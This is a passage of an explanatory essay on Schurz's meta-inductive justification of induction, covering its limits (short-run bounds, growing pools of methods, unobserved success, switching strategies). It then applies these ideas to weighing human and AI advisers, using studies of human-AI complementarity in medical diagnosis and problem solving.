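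Gerhard Schurz repairs the argument in *The Meta-inductivist's Winning Strategy in the Prediction Game* (2008) by applying induction to methods instead of events. A *meta-inductivist* records how well every available method, including astrology and clairvoyance, has predicted, and bases her own predictions on the successful ones. If a clairvoyant kept predicting correctly, the meta-inductivist would come to rely on the clairvoyant.

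In one version, each method's weight is the amount by which it has outperformed the meta-inductivist so far, and methods that haven't outperformed her get no weight. Suppose she has lost 10 points through bad predictions, while methods A, B and C have lost 6, 8 and 12. A gets a weight of 4, B gets 2 and C gets nothing. If A gives a 90 percent chance of rain and B gives 60 percent, she predicts 80 percent.

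If there are K methods and each prediction's loss is between 0 and 1, the forecaster's average loss after n predictions exceeds the best method's by at most √(K/n). This bound shrinks towards zero as n grows, and it holds even if an opponent picks the events to mislead her. The proof requires that the loss from the average of two predictions is never greater than the average of their losses, which is true of the usual ways of scoring probabilities.

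This makes the meta-inductivist *optimal* among the methods *accessible* to her. *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* (Bakshi, 2025) defines a method as accessible if she knows its predictions and keeps a record of its success. Being optimal doesn't make her superior in every world. If all her advisers predict badly, she will do about as badly as the best of them. Someone who happened to follow the best adviser from the first day will usually stay slightly ahead of her total, because the meta-inductivist needed time to find out which adviser was best.

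The no-free-lunch theorem seems to rule out even this, since every method does equally well under a uniform average over all possible sequences of events. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that this average assigns zero probability to all the worlds in which meta-induction wins in the long run. But there are infinitely many such worlds, and Schurz sees no reason to exclude them in advance.

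Over shorter periods, methods with the same average success can carry different risks. Averaged over every possible year of weather, a forecaster who always predicts rain does as well as a meta-inductivist who can consult both that forecaster and one who always predicts dry weather. In a year without rain, though, the first forecaster is wrong every day, while the meta-inductivist soon learns to predict dry weather. She does slightly worse in years when whichever forecaster has just been right keeps being wrong the next day. Schurz considers this small loss acceptable in return for protection against large ones. That seems sensible for most purposes, but it is a preference about risk, which the theorem can't establish.

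### How far the guarantee goes

A long-run guarantee would be useless by itself. As Sterkenburg notes, you could predict anything for a million rounds, then switch to an optimal method, and still be optimal in the long run. The argument therefore depends on the short-run bound, which is weak when there are few predictions. With ten methods, √(K/n) is 0.71 after 20 predictions and 0.1 after 1,000, where the worst possible average loss is 1. Better weights make the bound depend on the logarithm of K, and results are often better than the worst case, but someone choosing a surgeon can't expect much help from the bound.

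The number of methods also matters because, with an unlimited supply, some will always have a perfect record by luck. If 1,024 people each write down a different sequence of rainy and dry days for the next ten days, one of them will be right every day without any skill. Eckhart Arnold objected that the optimality result fails for infinite pools. Defenders of meta-induction answer that people can consult only finitely many methods at a time. In a 2019 sequel on the pool of strategies, Sterkenburg argued that the justification must also cope with a pool that keeps expanding. Proofs now cover pools that grow more slowly than exponentially. A new method has no record, so somebody still has to decide how much to trust it at first.

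Success also has to be observable. A meta-inductivist can't match an excellent forecaster who keeps her forecasts secret. Schurz fairly replies that a method you can't consult was never an option for you, but this doesn't address the more common problem of seeing results only for the adviser you followed. An employer who uses Steady every day and never sees Learner's scores won't find out that Learner has improved. Machine-learning researchers call this a *bandit* problem, after the slot machine, which shows you a payout only if you play it. The employer has to try Learner now and then, even on days when she expects Steady to do better.

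Bakshi raises a problem that more data can't remove. "Follow Learner" and "follow Learner until day 30, then Steady" have identical records up to day 30, so past success gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Schurz's reply resembles tracking the best expert. If the changes are rare enough, a meta-inductivist who scores only Steady and Learner can do nearly as well as the best plan for switching between them. This limits her losses over time, but on the morning of day 31 she still can't tell whether the lead is about to change.

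For this reason Sterkenburg concludes that the argument can at best justify following a successful method *for now*. Likewise, an adviser's large lead can be a good reason to take her advice today, but it doesn't justify no longer comparing her record with those of other advisers.

### A person, an AI adviser or both

Suppose a vineyard owner can ask an experienced neighbour or an AI model about frost and vine disease. The neighbour is right 90 percent of the time about frost and 60 percent about disease, while the model is right 70 percent of the time about frost and 85 percent about disease. If the owner asks about both equally often and keeps one overall score for each adviser, the model scores 77.5 percent and the neighbour 75 percent, so he will ask the model about everything. If he keeps a separate score for each field, he will ask the neighbour about frost and the model about disease,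 and 87.5 percent of the answers he gets will be right.

He should also discount old results. One simple way is to halve the running total each day before adding the new score. In field 1 of the earlier example, this puts Learner ahead after day 4, by 12.25 to 11.25, so the employer would lose 2 points instead of 6. With the two noisy agents, she would pick the weaker one about one morning in eight, compared with one in four if she used only the latest day. With slower discounting, she would make this mistake less often but take longer to notice a real change. A neighbour's judgment probably changes slowly, whereas a company can replace a model overnight, so the owner might start a new record for each version and trust that version cautiously until it has a track record.

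Using both advisers on the same question is, on average, worse than relying on the better one. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. But in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, by about a third of a standard deviation. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, as the vineyard owner's advisers do, although those experiments may have differed in other ways.

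Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out when a person and an AI together beat the better of the two on yes-or-no questions. If the two agree, the joint answer is normally the one they share, so any gain has to come from disagreements. To achieve a gain, the person must be right in more than half of the disagreements where the final answer follows the person, and the AI must be right in more than half of those where the final answer follows the AI.

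They checked this in seven medical studies, in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The combination did better than both the doctors and the AI in three of the seven. The table compares a study where it failed with one where it succeeded. The last two rows are calculated from the published counts.

| | Knee scans | Bowel endoscopy videos |
|---|---|---|
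| Doctors alone | 76% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 73% |
| Doctors with AI | 77% | 80% |
| Right when doctors kept their own answer against the AI | 46% | 79% |
| Right when doctors switched to the AI's answer | 69% | 60% |

The doctors did better on the knee scans with the AI's help, but they would have done even better by accepting all its answers, because they were wrong more often than right when they overruled it.

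In all four studies where the combination failed, the AI was more accurate than the doctors. Campagner and colleagues suggest that a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it. Their own counts at least partly contradict this, because the doctors in those four studies kept their original answers in 68 to 87 percent of disagreements. The doctors seem to have trusted themselves too often, or in the wrong cases. Most of the seven studies also used simulated AI systems, so the doctors had little chance to learn a real system's typical mistakes.

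Conversation with an AI may help more than a single piece of advice from it. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed the answers of 667 people to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Alone, the people got 55.5 percent right and GPT-4o, an older model, got 71 percent. People who could discuss the questions with GPT-4o did better than either, and they improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone. In separate experiments, people who received one-way advice did worse than people working alone on every question the AI got wrong.

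The people who did best alone did not always do best with AI. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that the correlation between the two abilities is at most about 0.64. If both abilities follow a bell curve, at least 28 percent of pairs of people would switch order when they start working with the model. An employer choosing someone to work with an AI system should therefore test the candidates with that system and keep a separate score for each combination of person and system.
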